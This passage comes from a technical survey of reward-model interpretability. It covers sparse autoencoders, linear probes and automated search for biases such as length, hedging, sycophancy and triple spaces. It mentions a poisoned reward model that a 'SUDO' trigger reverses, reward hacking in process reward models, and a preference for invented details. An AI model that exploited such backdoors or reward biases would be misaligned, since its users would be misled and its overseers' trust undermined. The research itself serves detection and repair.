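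To test the ranking, they reversed the labels of the top pairs and trained new reward models. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, after they reversed 5% of the labels.

| How the reversed pairs were chosen | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
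| By difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By safety latents | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Selecting pairs by latents lowered the safety score the most and didn't lower the chat score. Even at 0.5%, or about 510 pairs, it lowered the smaller model's safety score to 83.1. Removing the lowest-ranked pairs raised safety, but by a much smaller amount. With 4% removed, the safety score rose to 94.2 for the smaller model and 96.5 for the larger one, compared with 91.2–93.0 and 94.1–94.7 when 2% to 10% of pairs were removed at random.

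The latents evidently identify pairs that matter for safety. But neither of the other selection methods targets safety pairs, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4o could have chosen them equally well by reading the pairs directly. The main experiments also evaluate the reward models only on benchmarks, without training a policy against them.

### Deleting the latents behind a known bias

SAEs can also help remove a known bias. Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown formatting and the same answers without it. They looked for latents that were consistently more active on the formatted version, and deleted the top ten whenever a reward model scored a response. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models on the Hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to expose reliance on style. Most of the candidate latents were in layers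 1 to 3, as might be expected for surface features such as asterisks and pound signs.

Biases without such visible markers are harder to remove this way. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies text changes that make a reward model switch from the better of two responses to the worse one, even though people should still prefer the better one. One method uses GPT-4o to repeatedly paraphrase the words to which the reward is most sensitive. Another adds a warning to the better response that it may be harmful, and a statement to the worse response that it is helpful and safe. If a reward model was trained on poisoned data, inserting the word "SUDO" into the prompt is enough to reverse its choice.

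The experiments used an SAE on layer 12 of each reward model. A small neural network used the differences in latents between the two responses, averaged over tokens, to detect altered pairs. One method for repairing the choice suppressed the latents that the changes had activated most, and another learned a correction to the reward from all the latents. The table gives results on HH for two of the four reward models. The repair columns give the percentage of reversed choices that became correct again.

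| Reward model and change | Detected from raw activations (%) | Detected from latents (%) | Repaired by suppression (%) | Repaired by correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrase | 50.9 | 94.6 | 29.5 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, added phrases | 68.9 | 93.9 | 25.2 | 81.3 |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B, paraphrase | 51.4 | 92.7 | 35.4 | 26.6 |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B, added phrases | 73.6 | 98.2 | 50.4 | 92.0 |
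| Poisoned-Reward-7B, "SUDO" | 54.3 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 21.3 |

Detection was accurate in every row, but repair often failed. For paraphrases, the classifier recognized more than 90% of the pairs, while the better repair method restored only about a third of the choices. The latents that reveal a change in the text are not necessarily the ones that change the reward. An auditor can easily mistake one kind for the other by ranking latents by how well they separate two groups of responses, without deleting any. Suppression with the settings used for paraphrases also lowered the accuracy of a reward model based on Qwen3-4B from 83.0% to 59.6% on the general benchmark RewardBench 2.

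Some of the latents' advantage over raw activations may come from when the averaging was done. The latents are computed from the raw activations, so they can't contain extra information. But the raw activations were averaged over the whole response before classification, which can dilute a brief signal, while the SAE processed each token before averaging. The paper's main experiments didn't train a policy, and it suggests monitoring such latents during policy optimization as a next step.

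### A reward model made of latents

Riggs and Brinkmann could not account for the whole reward because their latents only approximate the activation, which later layers then process further. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid this by building the SAE into the reward model. Their design, SARM, trains an SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, discards all later layers, and computes the reward as

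r = Σ wᵢ zᵢ,

a weighted sum of the latents at the response's last token. They keep the encoder fixed while training the weights and the remaining lower layers on 80,000 comparisons. Nothing in the reward is then unexplained, at least arithmetically.

This did not make the reward model less accurate. A 4.3-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary 7.5-billion-parameter model from Skywork, which also supplied the training comparisons. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. A 2-billion-parameter version scored 62.5. Zhang, Shi and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety-related latent by a constant. This raised the rewards of preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed those of other responses.

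For someone trying to predict training, the sum has a useful consequence. With SARM, the covariance that sets the early change in a feature f splits exactly into one term per latent:

Cov(f, r) = Σ wᵢ Cov(f, zᵢ).

An auditor could sample several responses per prompt from the policy and see which latents would push the policy toward longer answers, for example. The weights alone would not show this, because a latent with a large weight has no effect if it is equally active in every response to a prompt. Zhang, Shi and colleagues did not train a policy against SARM, so the decomposition has not been tested as a way to predict what a policy will learn.

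### How a latent gets the wrong label

Even an exact sum over latents is only as informative as the latents' descriptions. To describe a latent, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common. If those texts share several properties, the description may name the wrong one.

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) studied such a case. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a reinforcement learning run and trained an SAE on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, as it read them. At first, some latents seemed to distinguish good reasoning from bad. A selected subset had a silhouette score of 0.79, where 0 means that the groups overlap and 1 means that they are far apart.

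Several checks undermined this result. Over all 16,384 latents, the score was 0.005, so most of the apparent separation came from choosing latents that separated these same 2,000 solutions. An SAE trained on general text did not separate the groups at all. The solutions also differed in obvious ways. Among the good ones, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones, and the median length was 1,211 words compared with 453. A classifier that saw only length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUC of 0.70. (The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random good solution above a random bad one.)

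Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly track whether a solution is complete, but their evidence for completeness in particular is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The 0.70 figure varies by ±0.20 across test splits. A classifier based on word patterns also still reached 0.83 after they removed the words that mark a final answer, so other differences in vocabulary evidently separate the groups too. They are still right that simple properties of the text can explain much of what looks like a latent for good reasoning.

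The same doubt applies to some latents in actual reward models. SARM has a positively weighted latent labelled "ethical considerations", but one of the texts that activate it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The texts for "calculations and programming" include two that end by announcing a boxed answer, and a remark about reusable code that also appears under "general advice". Since SARM reads only the last token, some of these latents may respond to the way an answer ends. That would matter because a policy can learn to add a closing line much more easily than it can learn to handle ethical considerations. An auditor could test whether the latents respond to endings by adding and removing them while keeping the rest of the answer unchanged.

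Other labels are also questionable. GPT-4o describes the latent that Shi and colleagues rank first as content that engages in or promotes harm, yet the latent is more active in preferred responses. It may respond to any discussion of harmful subjects, including refusals. *SparseRM* (2025) presents latents from a small preference model as evidence that the model judges whether statements are true, but one of these latents responds to "concluding or summarizing statements".

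The choice of sample texts can also distort the labels. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained a small policy to write positive film reviews and applied SAEs to its activations. GPT-4 described 21 of 50 latents as detecting opinions about films, compared with 13 of 50 in the model before this training. All the sample texts were film reviews, so a latent for negative opinions in general would have looked like one for negative reviews.

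### Correcting rewards during search

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song et al., 2025) depends less on labels, because it selects latents with a statistical test and evaluates the result by whether final answers are correct. It studies process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. These scores guide a beam search in which a language model proposes eight next steps at each stage and the search keeps the four highest-scoring partial solutions. A wrong step with a high score can lead the search to a wrong answer.

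They trained an SAE on each layer of the reward model and labelled mathematically wrong but high-scoring steps from earlier searches as reward hacking. They flagged a latent as suspect if its average activation differed strongly between these steps and all others (an absolute t-statistic above 4). With eight latents per activation dimension at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, this means about a million tests, so several dozen latents could pass by chance.

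The correction replaced the suspect latent's activation with each of a range of values, recomputed the reward each time, and averaged the results, weighted by how often each value occurs in the data. The corrected reward therefore no longer depends on how active the latent was in that step. The correction lowered the scores of the hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and left normal steps almost unchanged, while the same procedure on random latents had little effect on either. This makes it unlikely that the chosen latents were mostly chance findings.

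Across three language models and two reward models, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9% to 79.5% on grade-school problems. On MATH, accuracy rose 3.4 points with the weaker reward model and 2.3 with the stronger one, which would make sense if the weaker one had more errors to correct. The paper reports no margins of error for these gains.

In this study, unlike the others on reward models, changing the latents affected a language model's final output. But Song and colleagues kept the language models fixed, so no policy could learn to exploit any flaws left in the corrected reward. They also identified the latents from searches in which hacking had already happened. The method therefore repairs known failures, and it is unclear whether the same latents could have been found in advance.

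## Linear probes on five reward models

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a linear probe can only test for a property someone already suspects, but it needs much less data. A few hundred examples with the property and a few hundred without it are enough. Fein and colleagues built probes for length, hedging, answer position and agreement with the user in five reward models, then edited the models to remove what the probes had found. The edit worked fairly well for length and hedging, unevenly for position, and badly for agreement.

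### A direction and how to remove it

For each example they took the activation h at the last token of the final layer, just before the reward head, which turns it into a score. The probe is the difference between the two groups' average activations, scaled to length one:

p = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖,

where μ₊ is the average over examples with the property and μ₋ the average over examples without it. To remove the probe, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

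h′ = h − α (p · h) p.

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component along p. Setting α = 0.5 removes half of it, and α = 1.5 reverses its sign and leaves it at half its original size. To remove several probes at once, they first make the probe directions perpendicular to one another.

In a hypothetical example where activations have only two entries, concise correct answers average (1, 2) and verbose correct answers average (5, 5). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so p = (0.8, 0.6). If the reward is w · h with weights w = (−2, 1), the concise answer scores 0 and the verbose one −5. A wrong answer at (2, 2) scores −2, higher than the verbose correct answer. Removing p moves both correct averages to (−0.6, 0.8), with a reward of 2, and the wrong answer to (−0.24, 0.32), with a reward of 0.8. Both correct answers now score higher than the wrong one, but the concise answer's lead over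 it has shrunk from 2 to 1.2 because those two also differed a little along p.

If the reward head is linear, as in the standard design, full removal changes the reward by −(p · h)(w · p), which is the same as replacing the weights w with w − (w · p)p. The two groups that defined p must then have equal average rewards, whatever the property, so only tests on other examples are informative.

As with latents, a property that is easy to read from the activations may not affect the reward. The formula shows that the reward depends on the direction p only if w · p is not zero. Even a large w · p doesn't prove that the property itself affects the reward, because p contains everything that differs on average between the two groups. For example, padded solutions have more words than concise ones, but they also have more explanation and a different vocabulary.

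### Length, hedging and position

Three of the reward models come from Skywork's second series and are built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The Llama-3.1-8B model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth is a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is OpenAssistant's older, smaller model based on DeBERTa, included for contrast.

To study length, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem in a set of grade-school maths questions 100 times. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, and had the same model rewrite the correct one at greater length (477 words on average). The probe is the direction from concise to verbose correct solutions. They then tested whether a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often when the correct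 solution is concise and when it is verbose. This test doesn't require deciding how long an answer ought to be, since padding should never make a correct solution score below a wrong one.

The hedging pairs contrast "The answer is X" with the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They come from four question sets covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the percentage of maths problems on which the correct solution scored higher, and the average drop in accuracy across the four sets, in percentage points, when the correct answer was hedged.

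| Reward model | Concise correct wins | Verbose correct wins | Verbose, probe removed | Loss from hedging | Loss, probe removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

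The DeBERTa model could not distinguish a concise correct solution from a wrong one, but it scored a verbose correct solution higher than a wrong one 84% of the time. Removing the length direction reduced its accuracy to chance, so its apparent accuracy had come from length. The four newer models instead lost between 7 and 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers curated against verbosity. Removing the length direction recovered most of the loss in three of these models and about a quarter of it in Skywork-Llama-8B.

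On ordinary instructions, three of the four newer models had a slightly positive within-prompt correlation between length and reward, from 0.07 to 0.13, so the maths results don't show that these models penalize length in general. They may penalize padded arithmetic in particular. When Fein and colleagues applied the maths probe to the varied responses in RewardBench 2, it cut the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in the DeBERTa model, as intended, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 in the AllenAI model. They describe the increase as undoing an overcorrection, which fits the maths results better than it fits these responses, where the correlation was already positive.

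Hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Most of the reward models also favoured the direct version when the answer was wrong, and Skywork-Llama-8B chose a hedged wrong answer over a direct one in only 0.7% of the maths pairs. Removing the probe eliminated nearly all of the average loss in accuracy and made the remaining preference for directness more sensible. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B had favoured the direct version on 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it got wrong. With the probe removed, those figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%. A large bonus for sounding sure had apparently hidden a weaker signal of how reliable the reward model's own ranking was.

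Every hedge in the training pairs used the same words, so the probe might have detected only that phrase. To check, Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where removing the probe changed which response won. On a ten-point scale of expressed uncertainty, GPT-5.1 rated the new winners 3.29 and the old ones 2.40. The difference is small, but it suggests that the direction covers more than one phrase.

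Fully removing the confidence directions can also discard useful information. A related test appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct responses, recorded which version scored highest, and correlated that level with whether the reward model had ranked the response first. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removal at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation at 0.35. The right strength therefore differs between reward models and has to be found by testing.

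Results for answer position were the least consistent. When the prompt listed options A to D, the DeBERTa model's accuracy on maths questions depended heavily on which letter was correct, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions. Removing the probes reduced this to 4.3 points. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the standard deviation was 7.6 points before removal and 7.7 after. When the options were in a running sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer was listed first or last. Removing the probes reduced this difference to 19.1 points.

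### What the edit did to selection

An edit that removes a bias is of little use if it also damages the reward model's other judgments. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any edit, and between 69.3% and 70.1% after removing the length, position or uncertainty probes, separately or together with the confidence probe. Fein and colleagues show statistically that the loss is below five points. That is a generous margin, since only about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard, but the measured losses are much smaller, at most about two points for any of the newer models. One might have expected larger losses, because Sun and colleagues report that directly suppressing activations harms reward models, and turned to sparse autoencoders for that reason.

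The edit can also change the size of the rewards. In one of the Skywork models, removing the uncertainty probe shrank the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy hardly changed. Shrinking the gaps to a quarter of their size would limit how far the policy moves about as much as making β four times as large. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the scale of the reward before and after the edit, since the change doesn't show up in ranking benchmarks.

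The best-of-N test comes closer to actual use. Fein and colleagues made new length probes from 293 AlpacaEval prompts, contrasting the two longest of 64 responses with the two shortest, and tested them on 512 other prompts. The average absolute within-prompt correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04, whereas the pooled length calibration had raised it to 0.12. A length-controlled judge preferred the edited reward model's choices to the original's in four of five cases, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%.

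The AllenAI model was the exception. Its length correlation moved from −0.061 to −0.011, almost exactly as intended, yet the responses it chose won only 46.2% of the time. Evidently a length correlation near zero does not guarantee better selections. The responses with the highest edited rewards may have changed in some other way, and Lamparth and colleagues show that one cannot tell from length statistics alone whether the pressure has moved to another feature.

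Maths answers give a cleaner measure of quality. Average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from the DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four averaged 69.4% before and after. Their scores already had almost no correlation with length within these prompts, so there was little to repair.

None of these tests trains a policy. Fein and colleagues state that they did not examine how far language models learn these biases during RLHF, and that the starting model, the algorithm and the sampling may also matter. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does train policies after a similar edit. It finds individual neurons that correlate strongly with five spurious features, replaces their activations with median values, and uses the edited reward model to label preference pairs for DPO. The paper reports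 that the resulting policies are more truthful. This supports the repair, but it doesn't show that we can predict which biases a policy would have learned from the unedited reward model.

### Sensitivity to the style of particular models

Reward models learn partly from text that other language models wrote, and might learn to reward those models' style. To test this, Fein and colleagues gave 4,800 chatbot responses to ten language models and recorded the log-probability per byte each model assigned to each response. They then subtracted the median of the other nine models' values from each model's value. A positive difference means the response is more typical of that model than of the rest. Finally, they correlated this difference with the reward.

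The correlations were generally weak, averaging 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. None of them had its highest correlation with text typical of the language model it was built on, and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a slightly negative correlation with text typical of Qwen3-0.6B (−0.05).

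Fein and colleagues call this contamination of the reward, but their evidence does not establish that. They did not hold quality fixed, and text to which a fairly capable model assigns high probability may be better text. They also pooled the correlation over prompts, a practice they criticize when the feature is length. The result is still a reason to check for this correlation before pairing a reward model with a policy. If the effect is real, a policy could gain reward by writing like Qwen2.5, and counting words or bold headings would not reveal it.

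### Agreement with a wrong suggestion

Sycophancy is harder to define than length because agreeing with the user is often correct. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions where a reward model scored the right answer highest when the prompt contained no opinion. They then added a sentence where the user suggests an answer. The table shows how often the reward model favoured the response that agreed with the user.

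| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agreement with a right suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

The first column should be zero, since the reward models had ranked these questions correctly on their own. The best model still switched to the user's wrong answer about 24% of the time, and the worst switched 63% of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B was almost as bad as the DeBERTa model, despite scoring well on RewardBench 2 (79.8%).

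The second column should be 100, and values below that make the first column harder to interpret. Skywork-Llama-8B abandoned the right answer in 11% of cases after the user had endorsed it, which can't be deference. Some of the switching would probably occur with any change to the prompt. A control prompt that mentions an answer without endorsing it would help separate the two effects. Deference is the likelier explanation for the AllenAI model's switching, since that model hardly ever abandoned a right answer the user supported.

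The projection that reduced the other biases did poorly on the bias toward agreeing with suggestions. Averaged over the five reward models and four question sets, agreement with wrong suggestions fell only from 44% to 38%. Fein and colleagues also tested correct suggestions on questions that the reward model had ranked wrongly on its own, where they ought to help. Agreement with correct suggestions fell from 51% to 27% on these questions. In the AllenAI model on maths, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%, while agreement with correct ones fell from 96% to 28%.

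This is partly because the probe was built from examples that contrast agreeing with disagreeing, regardless of whether the user's suggestion was true, so its direction represents agreement in general. Subtracting that direction acts like a fixed penalty on every response that sides with the user.

Fein and colleagues looked for a better probe, one that separates undeserved agreement from deserved agreement. For each bias, they trained a linear classifier on the final-layer activations, removed the direction it found, and trained another. For length in the AllenAI model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509 (chance is 0.5), so one direction held nearly all the information. For deserved versus undeserved agreement, the first classifier reached an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models, so there was often no usable direction to remove. They conclude that the reward models entangle the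 two kinds of agreement.

That conclusion may hold only for the final layer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) applied the same difference-of-means method to every layer of ordinary chat models, using arithmetic and simple factual questions that the models could answer correctly. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine was 0.07, and in the middle layers probes distinguished the two behaviours with an AUC above 0.97. After layer 30 the directions became somewhat more similar again. Adding the sycophantic agreement direction to the activations changed sycophantic agreement by an average of 17 percentage points across layers, and genuine agreement or praise by about one point at most.

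These results come from chat models answering well-structured questions, and a reward model's activations may be organized differently. They still suggest trying the edit at a middle layer of a reward model before giving up on linear methods. Flattery again had a separate direction, so an auditor who finds that a reward model gives little reward for undeserved agreement still knows little about whether it rewards praise.

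### Charging for sycophancy during selection

An earlier study had already used the middle layers. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear classifier on a reward model's activations and subtracted its output S from the reward:

new reward = R − λS.

This changes only the score, not the activations, so S can come from any layer. They chose layer 16, where the classifier was 94% accurate on held-out examples. When they trained it only on opinion questions, it flagged every agreement, so they added film reviews with a clear right answer and labelled a response sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. The full training set had about 400 examples, including feedback on poems. They set λ so that, among responses to the same request, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward.

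The test asked OpenChat-3.5 to comment on poems that the user said they liked, said they disliked, or gave no opinion on. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. Sycophancy was measured as how much more often saying they liked the poem made the comments more positive than saying they disliked it did. Best-of-N selection with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, widened this gap as N rose to 32, but narrowed it when the penalty was applied.

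The penalty changed what the selection favoured, which the projection did not do for agreement. But the two studies measured different things. Praise for a poem has no right answer, so the poem test can't show whether the penalty preserved deserved agreement, and Papadatos and Freedman did not check whether the comments stayed useful. One of their training sets was also made up of poem feedback, so success on poems is less surprising.

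Shapira and colleagues later worked out how large such a penalty needs to be. Let A be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses to a prompt, and C the same average over its correcting ones. If A is larger than C, a penalty of

β × log(A/C)

on agreement keeps the optimal policy exactly as agreeable as the reference. If every agreeing response scores 0.2 more than every correcting one, the penalty is simply 0.2. They prove that no other policy meeting this condition stays closer, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would aim for. The penalty applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong, however, so something must first identify those prompts, and that is the distinction the final-layer classifiers in the five reward models could barely make. They also warn that any detector of agreement has errors, and that a policy trained against it may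 learn to exploit them. Best-of-32 puts far less pressure on a detector than a full training run would.

Papadatos and Freedman also tested Starling-RM, the reward model that Starling-LM's developers had used to train it from OpenChat-3.5. Selecting among OpenChat-3.5's responses with Starling-RM clearly reduced sycophancy as N grew, even without the penalty. Yet Starling-LM was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. If that increase is real, training changed sycophancy in the opposite direction from best-of-N selection, but the increase was marginal and the comparison used only 100 poems, so it may be noise.

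## Automated search for biases described in words

Automated search needs only a reward model's scores, while linear probes and sparse autoencoders also need access to its internals. Those internal methods are therefore worth the extra work only if they find something the search misses. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues built such a search and applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, called Skywork-Llama-8B above. They mention that their initial attempts to find bad features through sparse autoencoder latents were less successful.

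### Two measures of a bias

The search describes each feature A in words and measures it on counterfactual pairs in two ways:

R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A),

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the response with A, counting ties as half.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as the judge in place of people. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model favors it (R(A) > 0) and the judge disfavors it (J(A) < 0.5).

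This criterion is narrower than the definition of a spurious feature used so far. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9, but the judge was indifferent (0.50), so the phrase did not count as a bias. A policy could still easily learn to add a phrase that raises the reward without making the answer worse for the reader.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues also define another measure, the average reward of the policy's responses that happen to contain A minus the average reward of those that don't. This difference gives the direction of the policy's first change. They based R(A) on edited pairs instead because a rare feature hardly ever appears in samples. R(A) therefore works for features that no policy has produced yet, but it is a less direct guide to what training will do.

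### The search loop

The researchers wrote short descriptions of 20 topics, such as workplace emails, Python debugging and requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models write the user prompts. They searched each topic separately because a reward model may favour a feature in one kind of answer and penalize it in another.

Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, first answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads several answers to one prompt and lists features that are more common in the low-scoring ones. The scores it sees are reversed, so it looks for faults in the answers that the reward model actually scored highest. Its instructions don't mention reward models, because doing so might lead it to repeat biases described in its training data. After near-duplicates are removed, this stage produces up to 64 candidates.

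GPT-5-mini then edits sampled answers to add each candidate feature and is told to leave everything else unchanged, including mistakes. Scoring the original and edited answers on a batch of 16 or 32 prompts gives R(A) and J(A). The program drops some of the candidates with negative R(A), then some of those with J(A) above 0.5. From the rest it keeps the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. A language model writes four variations of each, and the program tests these in the next round. After five rounds and 320 candidates, ten remain.

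### From typing errors to triple spaces

The most surprising discovery came from prompts asking for the assistant's opinion on politics. One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, so typing errors became a candidate bias. The table shows the later candidates derived from it.

| Round | Feature | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
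| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalized the first two features, so a search that kept only candidates with positive R(A) would have discarded both. The search presumably kept them because the judge almost never preferred them, which put them near the frontier. On unseen prompts, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.00 to 1.27, and the judge preferred them in only 2% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.2 corresponds to a predicted 77% chance that people prefer the triple-spaced answer.

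The effect of triple spaces on the reward depends heavily on the topic. They raised it by 2.37 in answers about conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 in workplace emails. The average effect was positive in 13 topics and negative in 7. Across all 20 it was only +0.07, so a test on an even mixture of these topics would have shown almost no effect.

None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so the covariance rule predicts no change in their frequency during training. Suppose a policy used them once in a million responses. With β at 0.1, a bonus of 1.2 would multiply the odds by e¹², or about 160,000, and the optimal policy would use triple spaces in about 14% of its responses. But a training run that drew 100,000 responses would have about a 10% chance of producing one example to reinforce. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, a policy may never learn some of the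 biases they found.

### Confirmation on unseen data

With 320 candidates per topic, some will look like biases by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the remaining candidates on held-out prompts, this time with three rewriters: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Both measures had to be significant after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested. They then removed duplicates by hand, along with features that people wouldn't mind. This left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics.

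They ran the final test on a third set of prompts. Testing 17 harmless features at a threshold of 0.01 would give at least one false alarm up to 16% of the time if the tests were independent. Multiplying every p-value by 17 keeps the risk to 1%. They also wanted evidence from at least two of the three rewriters, because a quirk of one rewriter might explain a single small p-value. For each feature, they set aside the smallest of the three p-values and doubled the next smallest to correct for picking the smaller of the remaining two.

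Ten candidates passed on both measures. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the three rewriters, and the share of sampled answers that had the feature before editing.

| Feature added | Topic | R(A) | J(A) | Already present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation from a named official, without a source | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1.6 |
| Technical terms explained in brackets | AI consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 | 5.5 |
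| Claim to learn continuously | AI consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 | 10.2 |
| Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | Political opinions | 1.16 to 1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 | 0.4 |
| Triple spaces | Political opinions | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Praise for staying vigilant | Conspiracy theories | 0.24 to 1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 33.1 |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 | 6.0 |
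| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.17 to 2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 16.5 |
| Checklist for reporting the behaviour | Unethical requests | 0.58 to 2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 | 0.0 |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 5.5 |

The last column helps separate curiosities from likely problems. Multiplying R(A) by p(1 − p), where p is the share in that column, gives a rough estimate of how fast each feature would spread at first if the policy's answers resembled the sampled ones and no other features interfered. Nobody has trained a policy to check this estimate, but by it, encouragement to gather evidence and suggestions to see a professional would spread fastest, while triple spaces and the reporting checklist wouldn't spread.

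The unsourced quotations appeared in answers to prompts about plausible events that never happened, where the right response is to admit ignorance or question the premise. After seeing that the reward model gave higher scores to these invented quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote their own description of a broader feature, the use of specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while the judge preferred the altered answer in only 15.6% of pairs. The researchers conclude that a description produced by the search may be one case of a wider bias, and recommend reading the pairs by hand. They also speculate that this preference helps explain why RLHF can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. This bias looks more dangerous than the one for triple spaces because language models already invent details.

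They also ran the measurement on familiar formats. Over 512 varied prompts, only bold text raised the reward (+0.39). Lists made almost no difference (+0.02), and emojis lowered it by 2.20. On 64 requests for how-to guides, however, lists raised it by 2.30. These results broadly agree with the format tests described earlier, and are another case where an average over varied prompts hides a strong preference on one type of prompt. But numbered steps suit a how-to guide, so R(A) alone can't establish that this preference is a bias.

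### How much depends on the rewriters and the judge

Each pair compares an untouched answer with an edited one, so anything else the rewriter changes can distort the feature's measured effect. Reber and colleagues addressed this by rewriting each text twice, which takes more compute. Wang and colleagues relied on strict instructions and on agreement between rewriters. They also had GPT-5-mini rate how minimal the edits were, and at least 95% of each rewriter's edits scored 9 or 10 out of 10.

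The rewards suggest more disagreement between rewriters. When two rewriters added the same feature to the same answer, the resulting changes in reward correlated at only 0.51 to 0.53, so about half of the variation seems to come from how each rewriter made the edit. The exception was triple spaces, where all three rewriters produced nearly the same distribution of reward changes, as expected for such a mechanical edit.

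Using only GPT-5-mini during the search probably also favoured features that happen to score well when GPT-5-mini adds them. On the final test, its edits gave the largest reward gain of the three rewriters for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. The most extreme case was long, multi-sentence bullet points in TikTok ideas, which raised the reward by 6.37 when GPT-5-mini wrote them but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two. The requirement that two rewriters agree excluded this candidate, as intended.

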